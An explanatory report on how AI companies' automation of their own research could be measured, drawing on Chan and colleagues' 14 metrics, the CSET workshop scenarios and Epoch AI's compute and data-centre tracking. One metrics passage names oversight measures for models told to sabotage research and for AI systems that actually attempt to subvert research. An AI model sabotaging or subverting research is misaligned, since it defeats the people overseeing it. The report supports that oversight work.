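# Monitoring the acceleration of AI research and development: proposals, institutions and their record

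## What monitoring would look for, and who can see it

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. Companies have used some software this way for as long as the field has existed, but the scale has grown quickly. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026, according to company figures collected in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

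In the mid-1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The current term is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human work. Monitoring means gathering evidence on how close companies are to that and whether AI progress is speeding up along the way.

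### The work, and how much of it AI does

A research project at an AI company starts with a decision about what to try. Staff then design an experiment and build it, mostly by writing code and assembling data. They run it, often across many machines, and analyse the results, which suggest what to try next. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly these stages. Companies tend to divide the work between research scientists, who choose hypotheses, try to explain unexpected results and decide which projects get computing time, and research engineers, who write the code, fix bugs and keep experiments from crashing.

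The use of AI in AI research began with engineering tasks. The *Technical primer*, an overview published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on November 30, 2026, lists writing and running code, repairing research infrastructure and carrying out experiments among the things AI agents now do. AI systems also help analyse results, for instance by spotting patterns across many runs. The hardest part of running experiments is keeping a very large training run going when things fail, and in March 2026 Chan, Padarath and colleagues found little data on how much AI helps with this.

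People still make most research decisions. In some projects AI systems propose and test their own ideas, but according to AISI, people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. That could change, since in one early experiment AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

Even so, delegation to AI is growing fast. The share of Anthropic's research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks, drawn from the company's own research, that experienced staff can finish in hours or days.

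### The feedback loop and its brakes

The loop begins when a company trains a model and sets it to work on the company's own research. Because the company can run many copies at once, it gets more research done each month. Some of that research yields a better model, which can do tasks the old one could not and may also do more work on the same chips. The company then sets the new model to work, and the cycle repeats.

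Chan, Winter and colleagues focus on software improvements because a company can deploy a better model almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

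A large workforce is not enough, though. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of improvement that earlier models of the loop had merged. Those models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the original GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. The slower of the two to improve sets the pace of research. If only efficiency improves, the company gets a huge number of AI workers who must wait for humans to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips across more tasks.

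Against both works the fact that ideas get harder to find. Researchers can remove duplicated text from their training data once, and after that they need a new idea. Tadepalli writes the speed of progress as

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

where A is the level of AI technology, R is research output and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below one when parallel researchers duplicate each other's work, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Whether the loop can sustain itself then depends on a rate of return. Suppose a company doubles all the research it has ever done. If efficiency more than doubles as a result, the gain more than pays for the next doubling, and progress accelerates. If efficiency less than doubles, each round buys less than the next one costs. A similar test applies to capability, where the quantity that has to double is the ceiling that human-only tasks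 place on research output. For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and people, both returns must exceed one.

Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations across the range of uncertainty, a self-sustaining acceleration occurred 49% of the time. That figure is not reliable, and is mainly useful for showing where the uncertainty comes from. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of about ten, and settling that quantity would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

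The model also omits some limits on acceleration. It counts the computing power needed to run AI researchers, but not the computing power a company needs to train models and test ideas. Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence on this constraint mixed. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. The constraint is weaker if small experiments predict well enough what will work at large scale, but nobody outside the companies has the data to tell whether they do. Training data could also run short. This is less of a problem in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check a model's attempts and the model can learn from the results, but progress in a field such as biology may depend on slow feedback from the real world.

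Waiting also slows research, because a training run can take three months or more, however clever the researchers who planned it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes is pivotal but neglected, and that growth towards a vertical line is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. Tadepalli's equation assumes that every gain feeds back into research instantly, so it may well overestimate the acceleration.

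### Capability, automation and acceleration

Discussions of AI research acceleration tend to conflate how capable models are at research tasks, how much of AI companies' research is automated, and how much faster AI improves as a result. Evidence about one of these is often weak evidence about another.

Capability is the easiest to test, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. But a benchmark score does not measure how much work a company delegates to AI. Most benchmarks cover software engineering, and very few cover the choice of what to research. Benchmark tasks also have clearer instructions and clearer tests of success than real tasks.

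Automating one part of research can speed up the whole by much less than intuition suggests. In a hypothetical ten-week project, researchers spend two weeks writing code, three weeks deciding what to try and interpreting results, and five weeks waiting for experiments to run. If AI took over nearly all the coding and finished it in half a week, a measure such as "share of code written by AI" would rise from near zero to near 100%. The project would still take eight and a half weeks, so work would proceed only about 18% faster. Even if the coding took no time at all, the gain would be only 25%.

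Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster, and the part that wasn't sped up soon takes most of the remaining time. The calculation assumes that researchers keep working in the same way. If coding took almost no time, they might try ideas they would once have dropped as too laborious, and the real gain could be larger than 18%. An observer who saw only the speed of progress could also overestimate AI's contribution, since a company that buys many more chips may progress faster with no change in automation.

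Measuring acceleration requires some unit of progress, and the usual ones start from computing power, which people in the field call compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a given amount of compute buys, and a single improvement in it is a compute multiplier: a technique that reaches the same performance with half the compute has a multiplier of two. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that trains its next model with three times the compute, using methods twice as efficient, has raised effective compute sixfold. (Tadepalli uses the same phrase for something else, the amount of research labour that a company's chips can supply.)

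The acceleration factor is the present rate of progress divided by the rate in an earlier period, which must be stated for the figure to mean anything. If effective compute used to grow fourfold a year and now grows sixteenfold, one year now brings as much progress as two years did before, so the factor is two.

### Who can see what

Much of the evidence is available only inside companies, mainly because of internal use, which is a developer's own use of its models, including those it has not released. Staff at the leading companies often start working with a new model before the public can, so outsiders who test released models are measuring the tools of some months ago. This delay hides more as progress speeds up. If the pace doubles, holding a model back for three months hides advances that would previously have taken six. A company whose lead depends on automated research also has a reason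 to hold its best model back for longer.

Four kinds of monitor work around this, from different positions:

- Independent trackers, such as the research group Epoch AI, test released models and estimate things like companies' use of compute from public sources.
- The companies themselves know what their unreleased models can do and how their staff use them, and they publish what they choose.
- Outside assessors with access go in and look at confidential material, usually on terms that the company has agreed.
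- Governments can ask for information in confidence or compel companies to hand it over, and some have technical bodies of their own, as the UK has in AISI.

Company disclosures are patchy. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: collecting the data takes effort, the details could help a competitor, and a company seeking investment may prefer figures that support its story. Even with inside access, an evaluator may not be able to publish its evidence. The evaluation nonprofit METR studied Anthropic from the inside in autumn 2026 and found that it was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As for governments, Chan, Winter and colleagues judge that current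 reporting rules either do not adequately cover internal research or do not specify which indicators companies must report.

The main argument for collecting the data is that AI progress could become too fast for safety work. AISI warns that there could be too little time to measure what models can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards, including against models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The data also matters for oversight, because a company that delegates more of its research to AI has to know whether human reviewers are keeping up with what the AI produces. For this reason, the 14 metrics that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose cover more than speed.

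### Why experts disagree about how far it will go

Some people who have looked at the same facts see little cause for alarm. They see coding agents as tools like the programming languages that replaced machine code and the spreadsheets that replaced paper. Those tools made people much more productive while leaving them in charge.

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, holds a milder version of this view. Lambert expects AI tools to become central to building AI and to bring rapid progress, but thinks friction will keep the trend closer to linear than exponential. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but Lambert doubts that this success will carry over to what the best researchers do, which is to make many ideas work together without making anything else worse.

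In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) emphasizes the importance of being able to check results. Recent gains have been largest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can mark answers right or wrong and developers can train on the marks. Open-ended research can't be marked this way. Salvaggio cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and had the human researchers grade the results. The agents coped with the engineering but did poorly at the rest, and they kept pursuing approaches that had obviously failed.

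This is good evidence that the agents tested could not complete the full research cycle without human help. It is much weaker evidence against acceleration, because those agents worked alone, while agents inside companies mostly have people to choose the direction and decide when to stop.

Could better data settle the matter? Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the disagreement to a closed workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy experts in July 2025, and Toner and colleagues report that participants kept talking past one another because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. They describe four:

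- **Explosion.** AI takes over a growing share of the work, and the productivity gain climbs from perhaps 20% to tenfold and then far beyond, as faster progress wears down each remaining bottleneck.
- **Fizzle.** Automation rises in the same way, but each round of research yields too little to power the next, and capabilities level off early.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI automates coding and experiments but never certain other tasks, such as devising whole new research programmes, and those tasks hold the overall pace to something manageable.
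- **Expanding pie.** Each time AI takes over a task, researchers discover that further progress needs some new contribution that AI cannot yet make. Progress may be very fast, with people still at the centre of it.

These scenarios are hard for a monitor to tell apart because their early stages look alike. A rising share of AI-written code, for example, is consistent with all of them. Each camp can also explain away awkward results. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expected slow progress took it as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools that someone would soon fix. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect fast progress count it as momentum, while sceptics reply that these tasks were easy to specify and check, and that AI is simply nearing the point where progress stalls.

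Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to detect an explosion or to rule one out in advance. But the participants agreed that collecting the data would be highly valuable, and some observations bear on the dispute. If researchers at the leading companies keep finding new work that only they can do, that supports the expanding pie view. If they run out of such work while effective compute grows faster and faster, it becomes very hard to keep describing the AI as a better spreadsheet.

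## Choosing what to measure

No single measure would settle that dispute, so monitoring proposals combine many. Chan, Padarath and colleagues made the fullest proposal in March 2026, setting out 14 metrics in four groups. Experimental metrics come from testing AI systems under controlled conditions, survey metrics from asking staff, and operational metrics from recording research work as it happens. Organisational metrics cover a company's staff, spending and rules.

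Five of the 14 metrics concern human oversight: how often a company's safeguards catch a model told to sabotage research, how models misbehave in tests, how many defects AI's work contains, how often AI systems actually try to subvert research, and what they are allowed to do without human approval. The other nine relate to acceleration.

### Testing models, with and without people

Scores on research tasks are the easiest evidence to get, and companies already publish many of them. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software, MLE-bench uses machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle, and PaperBench tests whether an agent can replicate research papers from scratch. Higher scores mean AI could take over more of the research work. Chan and colleagues also want separate scores for safety research, because its results are harder to measure and AI may therefore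 speed it up less.

These scores can mislead even when the tasks are realistic. Many tasks come from public websites, so a model may have seen the answers in training. Scores also depend on the software that developers wrap around a model to give it tools, which makes results from different companies hard to compare. Benchmarks also saturate, meaning the top models get nearly everything right and the scores no longer show further progress. METR's time horizon measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR designed the underlying tasks to avoid saturation, but Chan and colleagues note in a companion post that even these can saturate quickly. Companies readily share strong results, which help with marketing and recruiting, but they may leave out weak ones.

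Most benchmarks also test AI working alone, while most researchers use it as a tool. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked researchers how they would design such tests. Five suggested measuring how much more people get done with AI tools instead of testing autonomous agents.

Chan and colleagues propose a trial that gives the same research tasks to people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI. If AI alone did best, people would be adding little, and more automation would be possible. If the mixed teams did best, people would still be contributing something, but what they contributed would depend on the rules of the trial. The result would be evidence that checking is useful if people mostly checked the AI's work, but not if they did half the tasks themselves and left the rest to the AI.

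Such trials can produce unexpected results. Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools sometimes slowed software developers down. But trials are expensive, because the organisers have to recruit skilled engineers and run every version of the experiment side by side. They are also hard to repeat, since next year's participants will have different skills. Companies may not welcome the results, because finding that mixed teams did far better than AI alone would undercut advertising for AI agents, and finding that AI alone did best could alarm the public.

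Compute efficiency measures what research has achieved, unlike benchmarks and trials, which measure what AI could do for research. It is tracked as the percentage by which the compute needed to reach a fixed score falls in a year. If AI is producing better methods faster, the improvement should be large and sustained. A company can work out a partial figure from past training runs, but it may have to train extra models that it will never release to get an accurate one. Leading companies may be more willing to publish the result than those behind.

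It is hard to tell what caused a gain in efficiency. It could come from better methods, better data or larger training runs, because some methods work better at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with about 10¹⁵ training operations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as many. A company that only trained bigger models could therefore appear to be discovering better methods. Efficiency can also improve when the best models do not. For example, scoring 50% on a benchmark might take less computation every year even if no model can score above 75%.

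### Asking researchers and tracking their time

Surveys are easy to run, and a company reveals little by publishing the results. Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers how many hours a week AI saves them on each kind of task, whether it could replace a newly hired junior researcher, and how much they expect it to speed up AI progress over the next six months. Comparing answers across teams would show whether safety researchers gain as much as those who train the models.

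Survey answers are subjective and can be wrong in either direction. Researchers may overrate a tool because it is new, then underrate it later because they have come to expect more. Surveys can also miss the largest gains, because once AI does a task entirely, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave it out of their answers.

Time-tracking software could measure how researchers spend their time without relying on their impressions. It could use AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen, separating work such as writing code and designing experiments from work such as instructing an AI assistant and checking its output. A large shift toward instructing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation. However, someone would first have to build the software and persuade staff to accept it. It would also miss some important work, such as thinking about a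 problem on the way home, and would not show whether half an hour of reviewing AI's code was easy or exhausting. Detailed records could reveal a company's research priorities to competitors, so a company is more likely to share broad categories.

Neither method gives much information about who sets the direction of research, the part of the work that people have handed over to AI least. To measure this, Chan and colleagues propose a survey about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, how to divide compute between teams and whether to release a model. Staff would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, raised a risk that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. A company could add these questions to the forms it already uses to approve training runs.

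AI's involvement in decisions is one of the two metrics that Chan and colleagues rate as most sensitive, because researchers' answers would expose a company's strategy. Those answers could also be distorted, since researchers may not want to admit how much they relied on AI. A rise in AI's involvement does not necessarily mean faster progress, because the decisions could be getting worse.

### Counting staff, compute and money

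Companies already record how many researchers they employ, and that number could fall if a few people with AI can do what used to take many. A widening gap between the best and worst performers could be another sign, because it would suggest AI tools help some people far more than others. Companies are reluctant to publish salaries and performance data, but outsiders can estimate headcount from sites such as LinkedIn.

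Headcount is nevertheless a poor warning sign of automation. It rises and falls with funding, the job market and changes of strategy. More importantly, it could stay high or even increase until automation is nearly complete, because each remaining human task becomes more valuable as AI speeds up the others. Toner and colleagues add that if automation comes quickly, companies could sideline researchers before hiring and firing patterns change. They suggest watching the mix of jobs as well. A company that lays off junior research engineers while hiring research scientists may expect AI to do the engineering soon.

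A more informative measure is how a company splits its compute among training, experiments, evaluation, serving customers and internal inference, which means running trained models for its own staff. If internal inference grows faster than customer use, AI is probably doing more of the research. The comparison with customer use matters because a growing company would use more compute for everything. The split can still mislead, since a more efficient model does the same research with less compute, and customer demand can change for unrelated reasons.

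Companies already track their compute closely for budgeting, but they may not sort it into the same categories. Two proposals from November 2026, both written to support limits on AI development, could help. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to keep a database of all its compute that records each job's chip-hours and type of work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a standard definition of which uses of compute count as making AI more capable. They would rather count a harmless activity than miss a relevant one. That makes sense for a legal limit, but a monitor who used their definition would tend to overestimate how much compute goes into advancing capabilities.

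The last of the nine is the capital share, which is the simplest to calculate:

capital share = compute costs for research and development ÷ total spending on research and development × 100

As AI takes over work from people, companies' spending should shift from salaries to compute. Chan and colleagues consider the split between the two easy to produce, because companies already track this spending for budgets and taxes. They rate it as only moderately sensitive, since it shows the basic structure of spending but not specific techniques.

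Suppose a company's capital share rises from 60% to 80% in a year. At the start, it spent $6 billion on compute for research and $4 billion on staff and everything else. If its other spending has not changed, it now spends $16 billion on compute. The company may have spent the extra $10 billion on running AI agents that do research. But chips may have become more expensive, and the company paid $16 billion for the same amount of computing. Or it may have spent the $10 billion on one very large training run, in which case the share could fall back the following year.

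The split of compute would tell these cases apart, provided the company measured it in chip-hours or operations and not in dollars. Say that internal inference took 10% of research compute at the start. If only the price of chips went up, it still takes 10%. If the extra money went into one training run, it falls to about 4%. If the money went into research agents, it climbs to about 66%. (A share of 80% could also come from cutting staff and other costs to $1.5 billion while spending on compute stayed the same. Headcount would help to show that.)

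Even these two metrics together could understate automation. When an AI agent designs an experiment, the compute that runs the agent counts as internal inference, but the compute that runs the experiment counts as experimentation, just as it would if a person had designed it. Toner and colleagues suggest classifying experiments by whether people or AI mainly designed them. That would also show how much a company's leaders trust AI to judge what is worth trying.

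### Who should collect it

As the worked example shows, each metric has weaknesses that another can make up for, so Chan and colleagues want monitors to read them together. If staff report large time savings but compute efficiency improves no faster than before, the saved time may not be turning into progress. In their own example, which concerns oversight, they would worry if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work were becoming more common.

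They divide the work of collection among companies, outside groups and governments:

- **Companies** would start with headcount, the split of compute and the capital share, which are fairly straightforward. Time tracking would also be informative but takes more effort. To compare safety research with capabilities research, they would use benchmarks and staff surveys.
- **Outside groups**, such as research nonprofits, would estimate headcount and the split of compute from public sources. They would also build time-tracking software and design surveys for companies to use.
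- **Governments** would set up ways for companies to report in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals. The candidates are AI use in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the split of compute and the capital share.

Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy. Anthropic said the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment was confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Many leading companies stopped disclosing the compute behind their largest training runs in 2024. Chan and colleagues accordingly give the split of compute their highest sensitivity rating, alongside AI use in high-stakes decisions. But companies can change what they are willing to share. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates compute, and figures on how much research AI performs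 and how well people oversee its agents.

Accuracy is a harder problem, because most of the data would come from the companies themselves. A company that feared regulation could understate how much it had automated. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups check the results, or that companies hire them to run standardized surveys. Standard methods would matter even if every company were honest, because figures from companies that define a task differently can't be compared.

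### A common list of research tasks

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) tries to supply shared definitions. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 US jobs and their tasks. Economists have used it to estimate how many workers AI could affect, but it is too coarse for AI research. The closest job is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first of its 15 tasks is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe nearly everything an AI engineer does.

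Epoch AI therefore listed more than sixty tasks at leading AI companies, drawing on earlier studies and its own brainstorming. The tasks fall into six categories that follow the research cycle. The category for running things, for instance, covers watching training runs and fixing problems as they appear, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping models available to customers. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. It went into more detail on tasks that need good judgement, such as deciding whether to try a training method at larger scale, because people disagree about how well AI can do them.

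Each task has a rating for how far current AI automates it:

- **0:** AI adds nothing.
- **1:** AI is occasionally convenient, for instance for looking things up, but does not change how people work.
- **2:** AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of the work and reviews everything.
- **3:** AI does large parts of the task under close direction.
- **4:** AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result.
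- **5:** AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements, which it calls quite subjective. The list may prove more useful than these first scores. In a survey, researchers could report how much AI helps with each task, and a company could sort its records of internal AI use into the same categories. A monitor could also check which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers.

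Epoch AI hopes that forecasters will eventually be able to track the share of tasks that AI has automated. But a simple count would give every task equal weight. By Amdahl's law, if AI fully automated 55 of 60 tasks and the other five had taken up half the time, research would go at most twice as fast. The list of tasks could also become outdated. AI systems may not need to do some tasks, such as writing a memo to summarise results for colleagues, and they may make progress in ways very unlike human research, which the list would miss.

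### Warnings before and after the fact

Leading indicators change before companies automate more of their research, and lagging indicators change afterwards. Benchmarks can be leading indicators because a model has to be able to do a task before anyone can delegate it. Most company records are lagging indicators. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their own metrics have this limitation, and that there may be much less time left to act by the time these metrics show a worrying trend. Benchmarks can give earlier warning, but it is hard to forecast from a benchmark score how much work AI will really take over.

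The CSET workshop looked for earlier warnings in three abilities that AI would probably need for a high degree of automation. The first is completing tasks that take people months. The second is handling what Toner and colleagues call messy tasks, which have vague instructions, require a lot of background knowledge or have no clear test of success. The third is learning continuously, as people do, instead of relying on training and the information given for a particular task. In January 2026, only the length of tasks had a well-established measure.

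Toner and colleagues arrange benchmarks for research itself as a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas and, at the top, setting strategy and leading research. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. A realistic test of research leadership would need a company's code, data and records of past experiments. Companies keep these private, and a model might already have been trained on any public material used instead.

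This gap is serious because AI cannot fully automate research until it can do the work on the top rung, and evidence that it can may appear only shortly before full automation. As a partial solution, Toner and colleagues suggest timing how long AI takes to climb from each rung to the next. That gives some warning, but it assumes the last step will resemble the earlier ones.

The workshop also listed signs to look for inside companies. Besides spending and employment, these include the size of the tasks that staff delegate to AI, how often people have to step in, the share of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author, and the gap between a company's best internal and best public models. Toner and colleagues marked three of the workshop's indicators as especially valuable and especially easy to collect: the length of tasks AI can complete, measurements of research progress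 such as compute efficiency, and the impressions of researchers at the companies.

Researchers' impressions may be more useful than they sound, because metrics could miss the most important change. Chan and colleagues point out that if a single human task, such as choosing the direction of research, were the only thing holding a company back, progress could speed up dramatically once AI learned to do it, while the metrics barely changed. The people who had been doing that task would probably notice first.

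The share of AI research and development that AI does would matter even without any acceleration. In its November 2026 primer, AISI points out that the more of this work AI does, the more each generation of AI shapes the next.

| Indicator | Leading or lagging | Who can collect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on research tasks | Leading | Companies and outside testers | Tasks are tidier than real research, and top scores soon stop rising |
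| Trials of people with and without AI | Leading | Companies and outside researchers | Expensive, and hard to compare from year to year |
| Messy tasks and continuous learning | Leading | Companies and outside testers | Few good tests exist |
| Compute efficiency | Lagging for automation, but a direct measure of progress | Companies, with rough estimates from outside | Gains have several possible causes |
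| Staff surveys | Mostly lagging | Companies, or outside groups they hire | Answers are subjective, and expectations change |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Lagging | Companies, which could report to governments in confidence | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Researcher time | Lagging | Companies | Time spent is a poor guide to what people achieve |
| Headcount | Lagging, possibly by a long way | Companies, with estimates from public profiles | May stay high until automation is nearly complete |
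| Split of compute | Lagging | Companies, with rough estimates from outside | Companies sort their compute differently |
| Capital share | Lagging | Companies | Also rises with chip prices and large training runs |
| Ratings of individual tasks | Lagging | Outside groups by judgement, companies from usage records | Subjective, and may miss new kinds of work |
| Gap between internal and public models | Lagging | Companies | A company may delay a release for unrelated reasons |

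## Tracking compute, efficiency and general capability from outside

Some of these indicators can be estimated from public information. Chipmakers report their revenue, data centres need permits, and anyone can test a released model. Epoch AI, the research group behind the list of research tasks, publishes such estimates and updates them through the year.

Epoch AI gives its data away. Its *2024 Impact Report* includes an appeal for donations, and it sells custom research and advice. Some of its money has come from companies it measures. OpenAI sponsored FrontierMath, one of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's capability index, and some of DeepMind's safety researchers helped write it. According to its *Overview* of the index, Epoch AI has full rights over it. The code is public, so critics can redo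 the calculation.

### From chip sales to computing power

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its revenue from AI hardware every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales divides that revenue among Nvidia's chip models, using what the company tells investors, and then divides each share by the chip's estimated average price. If Nvidia earned $28 billion from its H100 chip in a quarter and charged $28,000 for each, it sold a million of them.

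Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations per second each chip is rated to perform. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Nvidia's own totals allow a rare check on Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales. Nvidia said that by October 2025 it had shipped four million Hopper chips and three million newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is about 8% too high and 15% too low. Other chipmakers disclose less. Epoch AI bases its estimates for Google's chips on what their supplier, Broadcom, tells investors, and its estimates for Huawei's on the work of outside analysts. It is least sure about Amazon's Trainium chips. The top of most 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is about twice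 the bottom.

Growth rates are safer than totals, because a price estimate that is wrong by the same factor every year cancels out. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 29, 2026 put growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months. In 2023 it was roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. (An earlier estimate of 3.3-fold a year measured the total stock of chips since 2022, so it included the 2023 surge.)

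A monitor can use this series as a control. If models improve faster while the supply of chips grows more slowly, better methods become a likelier explanation. But a chip's theoretical speed is an imperfect measure of how many AI agents it can run. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. A company could therefore run many more AI research agents than its chip count would suggest.

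### Data centres from above

New chips go into data centers, which are hard to hide. Epoch AI finds these sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Older satellite images show when construction began. Companies need air quality permits for diesel generators, and these permits often list the number of generators and the power each supplies.

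Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment reveals the power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres uses this formula:

power for computing = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from the width of the fans. A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity. To estimate computing capacity from power, they work out which chips the owner was probably installing at the time.

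Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Misreading an image can cause a much bigger error. Its analysts once mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, and its model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The database covers 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing. The largest by power is the Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Memphis draws less, 946 megawatts, but has more computing power, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI thought the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30%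 to 79%. The database misses many small sites, and some Amazon buildings have no cooling fans visible to satellites.

This series also gives early warning of much of the computing power that companies will have in two or three years, because Epoch AI includes sites under construction. Other groups could not easily reproduce all of the series. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not detail how to analyse the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own model privately.

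### Who uses the chips, and for what

Even a perfect survey of buildings would not show who is using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, often on secret terms. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use, millions of H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
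| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

These estimates rely much more on information from the companies than the chip series does. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI converted that into chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases matched Nvidia's sales. A second method, based on reported spending, produced nearly the same estimate for 2025 but one about a third higher for 2024. For Anthropic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. This competitor's estimate would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could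 explain the gap.

The split between research and serving users is even harder to estimate from outside. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research, about 60% of the total, and $2.7 billion on serving users, according to Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*, a chart based on Epoch AI data. Epoch AI's Anthropic data came from press reports on the company's finances, including projections that Anthropic regarded as optimistic. The split may also have changed since then, as Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

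Neither split separates internal inference from the rest of research. But Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Outsiders can follow such a series only if the data gets out of the company.

### Training compute, model by model

Estimating the compute behind a single model takes more guesswork. The usual method multiplies the number of chips by the length of the training run, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed reached in practice. A hundred thousand H100s running for 100 days at 30% of their top 8-bit speed would do about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the true share were 40%, the total would be a third higher. When a developer publishes enough detail, analysts can also multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of words or word fragments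 in the training data, then by six, the approximate number of operations per parameter for each word or fragment.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The largest training run it lists, for the 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Companies have opened much larger data centres and disclose less than they used to, so one of them has probably trained a bigger model without saying so.

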